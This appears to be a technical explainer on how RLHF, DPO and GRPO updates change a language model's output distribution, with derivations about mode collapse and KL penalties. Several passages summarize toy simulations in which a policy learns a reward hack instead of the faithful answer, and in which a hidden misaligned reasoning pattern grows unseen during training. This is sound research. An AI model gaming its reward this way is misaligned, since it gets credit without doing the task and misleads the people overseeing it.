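# How training on human feedback changes a language model's outputs: theory and experiments on the learning dynamics

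## How human feedback becomes an update to the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and an optimizer adjusts the language model so that it more often produces answers the second model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the series of steps that turns a model that only continues web text into one that answers questions. Each update changes parameters that the model uses for all its answers, so training on a few rated answers also changes the probability of answers that nobody rated.

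### The model as a distribution over answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, the network computes a score $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

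Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, and a language model fits this definition. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the full answer as the trajectory. Many implementations simplify this by treating the whole answer as one action with one reward.

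The softmax already links answers to one another, because token probabilities sum to one and raising one lowers the total for the others. The derivative of $\log \pi_k$ with respect to its own logit $z_k$ is $1 - \pi_k$, and with respect to any other logit $z_j$ it is $-\pi_j$. A gradient step on the logits that makes token $k$ more likely therefore lowers every other logit, with the largest decreases for the most probable of those other tokens.

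### From comparisons to a reward

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. Annotators then compare answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their comparisons. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer uses the scores to update the language model. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the standard, used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

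A comparison carries limited information. The preferred answer may well be wrong. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that it is only better than the alternatives the annotator saw. Training also often discards the strength of the preference. In early work at Anthropic, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, and the training reduced each mark to a binary choice.

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

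$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the model means minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the data, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Calling an answer good therefore requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects the update.

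### The objective and its gradient

The policy should earn a high reward without moving far from where it started. The standard objective, which training tries to maximize, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that pursues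 its score without limit can end up with answers that score well and please nobody. The objective has an exact optimum, the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, but a network moves towards it by gradient steps and may stop well short.

The gradient looks awkward at first, because the parameters determine which answers the expectation averages over. Three lines remove the difficulty. For one prompt, leaving out $x$ and the penalty:

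$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] &= \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. The third line, called the policy gradient, is an average over the policy's own answers, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling answers, scoring them and weighting the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its score. A common way to include the KL penalty is to subtract $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each sampled answer.

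Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward leaves the expected gradient alone, since $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)] = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$. What remains, $A = r - b$, is the advantage. For a batch of $B$ sampled answers the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

with learning rate $\eta$. An answer with a positive advantage gets a push up, one with a negative advantage a push down. Trainers use baselines to reduce noise, but in any single batch the baseline also decides which answers the update pushes down. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. Without a baseline the wrong answers contribute nothing. With the average reward as baseline, every wrong answer in a mixed batch supplies a negative gradient. The two versions agree on average over many batches and can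 still move the model quite differently in one.

The common algorithms are variations on this update:

- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the average of the whole group and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6; if four are, each gets 1.
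- PPO (proximal policy optimization) takes several gradient steps on one batch and weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time. It clips this ratio, so that a token stops contributing once it has moved more than a set fraction in the intended direction. GRPO keeps the clipping and drops the separate network with which PPO estimates its baseline.

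In PPO, clipping does not limit the size of the first step, because the ratio is then exactly 1, which is inside the clipping range.

### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective but needs no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no sampling. It treats the scaled log-ratio $h(y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ as the reward of an answer and puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula. The result is a loss on pairs:

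$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_c) - h(y_r)\big)\big]$$

For each pair, gradient descent on this loss moves the parameters along

$$\beta\, w\, (g_c - g_r)$$

where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the log-probability of the chosen and the rejected answer. The first term pushes the chosen answer up and the second pushes the rejected answer down, with equal weight. The factor $w$ lies between 0 and 1. It is one half at the start, approaches 1 on pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round, and shrinks towards 0 as the correct margin grows.

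The actual changes in probability can differ from these pushes. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it also falls when both answers lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more. Lambert describes this as a recognized weakness of DPO. Other answers must then gain the lost probability, and the loss doesn't specify which ones.

### Which model wrote the answer

Much of the dispute about these methods depends on the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy", which authors do not use uniformly. In most cases, an update is on-policy if the current policy produced the answer it trains on, and off-policy if an older version of the policy, another model or a person did. "Offline" means that all the answers existed before training began. Zhao and colleagues also separate who produced the answers from when they were produced, and count replayed answers from earlier policies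 as off-policy.

| Set-up | Who produced the answers | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, first step on a fresh batch | the current policy | on-policy |
| PPO, later steps on the same batch | the policy from a few steps earlier | slightly off-policy |
| DPO on a fixed data set | an earlier checkpoint, other models or people | off-policy and offline |
| Online DPO | the current policy | on-policy |
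| A run with stale samples | an older policy from the same run | off-policy, not offline |

A fixed data set sampled from the starting model is on-policy only for the first update, because training then changes the policy while the data stay the same. Lambert notes that "on-policy" is also used more loosely for preference data, to cover answers from the current family of models. In the strict sense, the term describes only the answers used to update the policy, so a PPO run can be on-policy even if its reward model was trained on comparisons of answers from an earlier checkpoint.

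An answer from a reasoning model can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and a system that waits for the slowest answer leaves most of its processors idle. Many systems therefore generate and train at the same time, using stale answers from a policy that is some updates old. Even with identical parameters, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different token probabilities, so exact on-policy training is an idealization. A probability ratio like the one in PPO can correct for part of the mismatch by changing how much each sampled answer counts, but it cannot supply answers that the older policy never produced.

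### What the learning rate controls

The learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the gradient, or the rescaled gradient in practical optimizers, and so sets how far the parameters move in one update. Several other settings also affect how far the model moves in total, and experiments often change more than one of them at once. Batch size is the number of answers in the average; a larger batch makes the update direction less noisy without changing the expected step. The total movement also depends on the number of steps. Halving $\eta$ and doubling the number of steps moves the model about as far when steps are small, but gives an on-policy run twice as many chances to sample new answers and adjust the direction of its updates.

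Unlike the learning rate $\eta$, the KL strength $\beta$ changes the optimum that the updates move toward. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference and the gradient of the KL penalty is exactly zero. So $\beta$ has no effect on the first policy-gradient update, however large it is, and restrains the model only after it has moved. DPO's gradient, by contrast, has $\beta$ as a factor, so under plain gradient descent doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on the first step as doubling $\eta$. According to Lambert, DPO became popular only after practitioners had found suitable data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates.

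### Rewards from checks instead of people

A growing share of reinforcement learning on language models uses verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The update is the same as above, except that $r$ comes from this program. Many recent experiments on learning dynamics use such rewards, so their findings may not all apply to human feedback.

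Arguments about how training on one answer changes the logits of another, or how a larger step or an older sample changes the update, should carry over from binary rewards to reward-model scores if they take the advantages $A_i$ as given. Findings that depend on the pattern of rewards are less certain to carry over. With binary rewards, if every answer in a group is correct, they all get zero advantage and produce no update. Reward-model scores almost never tie, so GRPO's normalization would scale even trivial differences within such a group up to the size of large ones, and the model would train on them.

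Training with verifiable rewards also differs from RLHF in its setup. Lambert reports that many reasoning runs use no KL penalty, and that training with verifiable rewards may repeat the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. A drift that appears under those conditions could be much weaker in an RLHF run with a penalty and fewer passes. A run with a reliable checker also can't show what happens when the policy finds answers that a reward model overrates. Tests have loopholes too, but a learned reward is wrong in more places, and optimization pushes the policy toward those errors.

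With either source of reward, the trainer sees very few of the answers whose probabilities the update changes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different answers of a hundred tokens, and a batch might contain eight answers to a given prompt. The update rule specifies how to push the probabilities of those eight up or down. The probabilities of all the other answers change too, partly because probabilities must sum to one and partly because they all depend on the same parameters. The neural tangent kernel measures this second effect. The question is therefore how the distribution over all answers changes after updates on a few of them, and how that change depends on who wrote those few and how large the updates were.

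## Small policies that can be solved exactly

A policy with two or three possible answers has the same softmax and policy gradient as a language model, and algebra is enough to work out how training changes it. Each answer has its own logit. Because the answers share no network parameters, they affect one another only through the softmax and the average reward. Any drift must therefore come from the objective or the update rule.

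At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the odds between two equally good answers are the same as in the reference model. Plain gradient steps on the reward instead keep raising the odds of the answer that was already more likely over the other, for as long as there is reward left to gain.

### The optimum of the penalized objective

For one prompt, the objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

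The candidate for its maximum is the reference distribution with each answer reweighted by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective makes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

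$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The constant $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that the same mathematics justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating a Bayesian posterior.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. If the reward of a sentence is the log probability that it is inoffensive, then $e^{r}$ is that probability, and with $\beta = 1$ the optimum is exactly the reference model's distribution over sentences, conditional on the sentence being inoffensive. For other rewards, one can subtract a constant so that none is positive, and $Z$ absorbs the constant.

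The penalty strength $\beta$ determines how much the evidence counts. Because $e^{r/\beta} = (e^{r})^{1/\beta}$, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while a weak one amounts to treating the observation as close to certain.

Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the best answer, or splits it in any way among answers that tie for best. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would prevent it. A model that always gave the same reply to a greeting would be a poor result, even if that reply were the best one.

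The Bayesian reading describes the optimal policy but explains little about how training approaches it, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. Earlier RLHF experiments had found that mean reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the posterior doesn't explain why. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a chosen KL distance. If so, many runs stop before reaching the optimum, which is then a poor guide to what they produce.

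### How concentrated the optimum can be

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. By mode collapse they mean that a policy puts nearly all its probability on one of several kinds of good answer. They argue that common settings make such a policy the correct solution, so even a perfect optimizer would reach it.

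Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value the paper describes as commonly used, the optimal policy gives the better answer $e^{100}$ times as often as the other, a factor of more than $10^{43}$. For practical purposes, the optimal policy gives only the top-scoring answer. This matters for human feedback because reward models almost never give two answers the same score.

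When two outputs have exactly equal rewards, as with a checker that gives every correct answer 1, the last term is zero and their odds are the same as under the reference model. A correct solution that starts out a thousand times rarer than another is still a thousand times rarer at the optimum, and lowering $\beta$ doesn't change this. The same is true if the penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which some implementations of GRPO may do by accident.

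Between these cases, $\beta$ determines whether the trained policy gives more probability to the answer that is likelier under the reference policy or to the one with the higher reward. In one small simulation, the two high-reward answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts a switch at $\beta = 0.25/1.9 \approx 0.13$, and the trained policies switched between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

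*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the policy cannot collapse. Since $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero, every answer that the reference model can give keeps some probability. The lemma is correct but guarantees very little, because an answer with probability $10^{-43}$ is still in the support of the distribution even though nobody will ever sample it. Whether the penalty preserves useful variety depends on the size of $\beta$ relative to the differences in reward.

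The phrase "designed to collapse" seems fair when rewards are unequal and the penalty is weak. It fits less well when rewards are equal, because the optimum then only keeps whatever imbalance the reference model had, so starting odds of 2 to 1 stay 2 to 1.

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments, the outputs became more concentrated than that. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended with a single answer. Most settled on 1, which was the more likely answer before training. The optimum cannot reverse the odds between answers of equal reward, so something in the training process must have led the runs that settled on 2 to a different policy.

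The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), changes the optimum itself. It picks an anchor $z$, the good answer with the highest reference probability, and replaces the reward of every answer $y$ above a quality threshold by

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

With this reward, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives every good answer the same weight, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}$. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs then produced the two numbers about equally often. A test closer to RLHF used a learned reward model and chat prompts. On a second reward model not used in training, MARA scored 1.45 or 1.60, depending on the direction of the penalty, and GRPO scored 1.32.

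### The path that gradient training takes

Now drop the penalty and follow the gradient. With one logit $z_i$ per answer, the mean reward is $J = \sum_k p_k r_k$, and the softmax derivative is $\partial p_k/\partial z_i = p_k(\mathbf{1}[i=k] - p_i)$, where the bracket is 1 if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise. So

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \sum_k r_k\, p_k\,(\mathbf{1}[i=k] - p_i) = p_i r_i - p_i \sum_k p_k r_k = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

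A step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta\, p_i (r_i - J)$ to logit $i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the policy samples answer $i$ and $r_i - J$ is that answer's advantage. Because the policy samples common answers more often, their logits change more than those of rare answers with the same advantage.

Let $a$ and $b$ be two answers that tie for the best reward $r$, with $a$ the likelier, and suppose that some third answer is worse. The logarithm of their odds is just the difference between their logits, and one step changes it by

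$$\Delta \log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = \eta\,(p_a - p_b)(r - J)$$

A softmax gives every answer some probability, including the worse one, so $J < r$ and the last factor is positive. The first factor is positive by assumption. The more likely answer therefore moves further ahead of the other, and the same argument applies at every later step. This holds for any positive learning rate, as long as the gradient is exact.

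The sign depends on whether the two answers' shared reward $r$ is above or below the average $J$. If $r < J$, their odds move towards even. Two equally rewarded answers that are not the best can first move away from even odds, while $r > J$, and then back towards them once the policy has improved enough that $J > r$.

In the smallest case, three answers have rewards $(1, 1, 0)$ and starting probabilities $(0.10, 0.05, 0.85)$, so $J = 0.15$. One gradient step with $\eta = 1$ changes the logits by $0.10 \times 0.85 = 0.085$, $0.05 \times 0.85 = 0.0425$ and $0.85 \times (-0.15) = -0.1275$. After renormalizing, the policy is about $(0.120, 0.057, 0.823)$. Both correct answers become more likely, but the ratio of their probabilities rises from 2 to 2.09. At the KL-penalized optimum, this ratio would be 2 for every $\beta$.

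A change from 2 to 2.09 looks harmless. To see where it leads, let the steps become very small. Write $S$ for the sum of all the $e^{z_k}$. Then $e^{-z_a}$ falls at the rate $p_a e^{-z_a}(1 - J) = (1-J)/S$, and $e^{-z_b}$ falls at the same rate, so the difference $e^{-z_b} - e^{-z_a}$ never changes. The three logits also keep the same total throughout. These two facts fix the whole path:

| Mean reward | Likelier correct answer | Rarer correct answer | Ratio | Same mean reward, ratio held at 2 |
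|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (start) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 and 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.2 | 0.33 and 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 7.2 | 0.60 and 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 21.5 | 0.66 and 0.33 |

The rarer correct answer's probability rises to a peak of about 0.13, when the mean reward is near 0.7, and then falls, although every sample of it still receives the full reward. Since $e^{-z_b}$ can never drop below the fixed difference, $z_b$ has a ceiling. The other correct answer's logit has no ceiling, and its probability eventually approaches 1. Late in training, the ratio of their probabilities grows only as the square root of the number of steps, because both updates shrink as the mean reward approaches 1.

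A KL penalty corrects the ratio only gradually. Its gradient is zero at the start, so the first step still moves the ratio to 2.09. As the policy moves away from the reference, the penalty begins to push down the probability of the answer that grew too much. The only fixed point of the penalized dynamics that gives all three answers nonzero probability is $\pi^*$, where the ratio is 2 again. With a small $\beta$, the ratio rises well above 2 before it comes back, so a run that stops early ends with a ratio that is still too high.

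### A different update, with no widening gap

The widening comes from the factor $p_i$, and this factor belongs to the update rule. Gradient ascent on logits measures the length of a step in the logits themselves. Mirror descent, an older optimization method, can measure it in KL divergence from the current policy. Its step multiplies each probability by an exponential of the advantage and renormalizes:

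$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{p_i\, e^{\eta (r_i - J)}}{\sum_k p_k\, e^{\eta (r_k - J)}}$$

In terms of logits, this adds $\eta(r_i - J)$ without the factor $p_i$. Two answers with equal rewards receive the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. From the same start, one step with $\eta = 1$ gives about $(0.216, 0.108, 0.676)$. This improves the policy much more than the gradient step did, and the ratio of the first two probabilities is still exactly 2.

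The mirror descent step has the same form as the KL-penalized optimum, with the current policy in place of the reference and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$, so a single step from the reference model with $\eta = 1/\beta$ gives $\pi^*$. Repeated steps without a penalty still concentrate the policy on the highest-reward answers, because each step changes the log-odds between two answers by $\eta$ times their difference in reward. Answers with equal reward keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

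Three-answer policies with the same rewards and the same starting probabilities can end with very different odds, depending on the update rule. Language model training is closer to the gradient step than to mirror descent, because an optimizer can change only parameters and cannot multiply each answer's probability separately. It is hard to say how close, because a real update also changes the answers' probabilities through the parameters they share, which neither formula includes.

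### Simulations with three answers

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, published simulations of this kind of policy in July 2026. With two equally rewarded answers and a worse one, the exact gradient always favoured whichever good answer started out more probable. The group also proves in continuous time that the ratio of that answer's probability to the other good answer's grows, and credits the first proof of this to Barzdukas and colleagues (2026).

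Training never uses the exact gradient. It samples a group of $G$ answers, and under RLOO (leaving out a constant factor) logit $i$ moves by

$$\eta\, \frac{n_i}{G}\,(r_i - \hat r)$$

where $n_i$ counts the samples of answer $i$ and $\hat r$ is the average reward of the group. The observed frequency has replaced $p_i$. An answer that doesn't turn up in the group has its logit left where it was.

In the worked example, a group of eight contains only the likelier of the two correct answers 39% of the time, and only the rarer one 16% of the time. If a group has one sample of the rarer correct answer and seven wrong answers, the update lowers the ratio of the likelier answer's probability to the rarer one's from 2 to about 1.8 with $\eta = 1$, and to 0.67 with $\eta = 10$. In the second case, the initially rarer answer becomes the more probable one, and the feedback then works in its favour.

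Geodesic's runs show this effect over whole trajectories. Twenty simulated runs started from a policy that gave the two good answers equal probability, which the exact gradient would keep equal. The runs stayed fairly close together with small steps and large groups, but with large steps and small groups they scattered, some towards one good answer and some towards the other. The first few samples had broken the tie, and later updates widened the gap. This could also explain the Qwen runs that settled on 2, though nobody has traced those runs.

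The group then gave the two successful answers different rewards. One represents doing a task faithfully, which works on 80% of tasks and earns 0.8 on average. The other represents hacking, or getting the reward without doing the task, and earns 1, while failure earns 0.

Under the exact gradient, a policy that starts with equal probabilities of the faithful answer and the hack converges to the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns the faithful answer first. Near the start, almost every output fails and $J$ is close to 0, so the logits of the faithful answer and the hack grow by about $0.8\,p_f$ and $p_h$, where $p_f$ and $p_h$ are their probabilities. The faithful answer's logit therefore grows faster if that answer is more than 1.25 times as likely as the hack.

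That lead is temporary. When the mean reward reaches 0.8, the faithful answer's advantage is zero, while the hack's is still 0.2. In this model, training on the exact gradient always reaches the highest reward eventually, so enough training brings the hack back.

The hack may take a long time to overtake the faithful answer. Once failures have disappeared, the log-odds of the hack grow by $0.4\,\eta\,p_f\,p_h$ per step, where $p_f$ and $p_h$ are the probabilities of the faithful answer and the hack. With $\eta = 1$, a hack that starts at a probability of one in a thousand needs about 2,500 steps to become as likely as the faithful answer. Mirror descent with the same $\eta$ would need about 35. The factor $p_h$ slows the growth of a rare hack, just as a rare correct answer's low probability slows its growth. The next section covers proofs about long stalls of this sort. At the KL-penalized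 optimum, a hack that starts at odds of one to a thousand overtakes the faithful answer only if $\beta$ is below $0.2/\ln 1000$, or about 0.03.

Sampling makes a good starting point less safe. From some starting points, Geodesic's finite-sample runs ended anywhere between faithful and hacking policies. Even when a starting point was safe under the exact gradient for that length of training, sampled runs from it had some chance of producing the hack early and then learning it. A low initial probability of the hack is therefore only partial protection if a single sample of it can cause a large update.

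A third simulation replaces answers with hidden patterns of reasoning, each of which leads to success or failure with some probability. An "aligned" and a "misaligned" pattern behave identically on the training task and differently elsewhere. Their training rewards are equal, so the mathematics is the same as for two tied answers, and whichever pattern was stronger at the start grows relative to the other. The training curves look the same in either case, and the difference shows only in behaviour on other tasks.

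Geodesic offers the toy models as intuition and says they don't prove that language models will show the same effects. The group lists things that might change the result, such as more than three actions, training on many tasks at once, and a policy that is not a plain softmax over separate logits. The last is a serious gap. In a network, "faithful" and "hacking" answers share most of their parameters, so an update on one may raise or lower the probability of the other in ways that three independent logits cannot represent.

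### Does the update equation cause collapse?

Before these simulations, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn suspected that the update rule itself contributes to mode collapse. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023), posted under the forum names TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn, they objected that policy gradients let a network extract unlimited updates from one kind of reward.

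Turner's example is a model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. The baseline is an estimate of the average reward, which in his version is reset to the latest reward after every sample. The first "wedding" has an advantage of 1 and raises the probability of that word from 50% to 73%. A "party" then scores 0.5 against a baseline of 1, so its advantage is −0.5 and the probability of "wedding" rises to 82%. After another "party" leaves the baseline at 0.5, the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5 and raises the probability to 88%. This cycle repeats indefinitely, and the probability of "wedding" tends to 1.

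The proposed fix compares each reward with a prediction for the chosen word rather than a prediction for the whole situation. Once the model has learned to predict that "wedding" earns 1, choosing "wedding" again has zero advantage. In this example, each word's logit rises by exactly its reward, and the policy stops changing when the probability of "wedding" reaches $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{0.5})$, or 62%. The final policy is the starting policy multiplied by $e^{r}$ and renormalized, which is also the KL-penalized optimum with $\beta = 1$, although training used no penalty.

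Readers of the post disputed the diagnosis. One commenter attributed the baseline's oscillation to its learning rate, which is 1 in the example, and added that for any constant rate there are cases that never converge. The commenter called this a standard textbook point and said that policies collapse because of poor exploration, not because the baseline oscillates. Turner answered that his method converges even with a constant learning rate, and that the oscillation did cause the collapse in his example. Another commenter noted that KL and entropy penalties already serve this purpose and are easier to analyse. Someone else asked about a choice between saving a life and committing murder, where the goal of training is for the policy to collapse completely onto one option.

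With the exact gradient and a perfect baseline, the logit of "wedding" rises by $p(1-J)$ at every step, where $p$ is the word's probability and $J$ is the expected reward. Since $J$ stays below 1, the logit never stops rising. The commenter is therefore right that the oscillation isn't needed. But exploration isn't the full answer either, because the exact gradient already counts every word at its true probability and the policy still concentrates. Turner is still right that, without a penalty, training keeps raising the logit of "wedding" however much reward the word has already earned. This is a property of maximizing expected reward.

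Einhorn tested the fix on a three-layer transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Under PPO, the model quickly settled on the best available strategy, which was to alternate between cooperation and defection. Under the new rule, it kept a mixture of strategies, but the mixture varied from run to run and seemed to drift slowly towards an equal mix of all strategies. If the drift is real, the method preserves variety by making the model lose what it has learned. In a footnote to the post, Turner adds that later evidence led him to think RLHF is less responsible for collapse in language models than he believed when he wrote it.

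### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make the case against expected reward directly. Their central theorem is the softmax gradient written for two outcomes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,(r_i - J) - p_j\,(r_j - J)$$

They conclude that collapse is inevitable regardless of exploration, entropy or KL regularization, or the optimization algorithm. The theorem is correct, but it does not support a conclusion that broad. A KL penalty changes the objective, and at the new optimum, outputs with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. Mirror descent maximizes the original expected reward without changing the relative odds of equally rewarded outputs.

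The paper's abstract also describes the log-ratio as moving in proportion to the difference in reward, which is true of mirror descent but not of the gradient in the theorem. In the three-answer example, the ratio grows with the square root of time, so the exponential growth that the paper infers is not guaranteed. The theorem does establish that gradient ascent on expected reward, with separate softmax logits and no penalty, widens the gap between equally good outcomes.

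Their correction removes the factor $p_i$ by dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome and treating that probability as a constant when taking the gradient. They call it inverse probability scaling. The logits then move by

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k$$

For two outputs with equal rewards, the log-odds now change by $-(p_i - p_j)\sum_k r_k$, which moves the two probabilities back towards equality. If no reward is negative and at least one is positive, the policy's probabilities converge to values proportional to the rewards. In the worked example, one step with $\eta = 1$ lowers the ratio of the first two probabilities from 2 to about 1.8, and training ends at $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$.

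GRPO with the scaling estimates each outcome's probability from its share of the sampled group. In a small grid experiment, two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. Without the scaling, GRPO found both early in training but finished with nearly all its samples at the end point with 35 paths. With it, the two stayed at comparable frequencies.

They then trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open language model from Google, on puzzles with many valid solutions and a checker that rewards any of them. The score was the share of all valid solutions that samples from the trained model recovered:

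| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs consistent with given observations | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures consistent with a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical expressions consistent with given outputs | 10% | 61% |

These gains are large, and they are averages over five random seeds with the same sampling budget. But the method is sensitive to its settings. On the causal task, the recovery rate ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the floor on estimated probabilities, and larger groups did not reliably help.

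The method looks difficult to apply to human feedback for two reasons. First, it ends with probabilities proportional to rewards, so the result depends on where the reward scale has its zero, and a Bradley-Terry reward model has no natural zero. For example, rewards of 1 and 2 give different probabilities from rewards of 11 and 12. Second, the model's scores can be negative, and probabilities can't be proportional to a mix of positive and negative scores.

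The other obstacle is deciding which replies count as the same answer. In the puzzles, a program reduces each answer to a graph or a structure, so different texts with the same solution count as one outcome. Without such grouping, eight free-form replies to a question are usually eight different strings, each with an estimated probability of one eighth. Scaling then multiplies all the rewards by eight, GRPO's normalization cancels the factor, and the update is the same as without scaling.

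## Proofs that learning can slow almost to a halt

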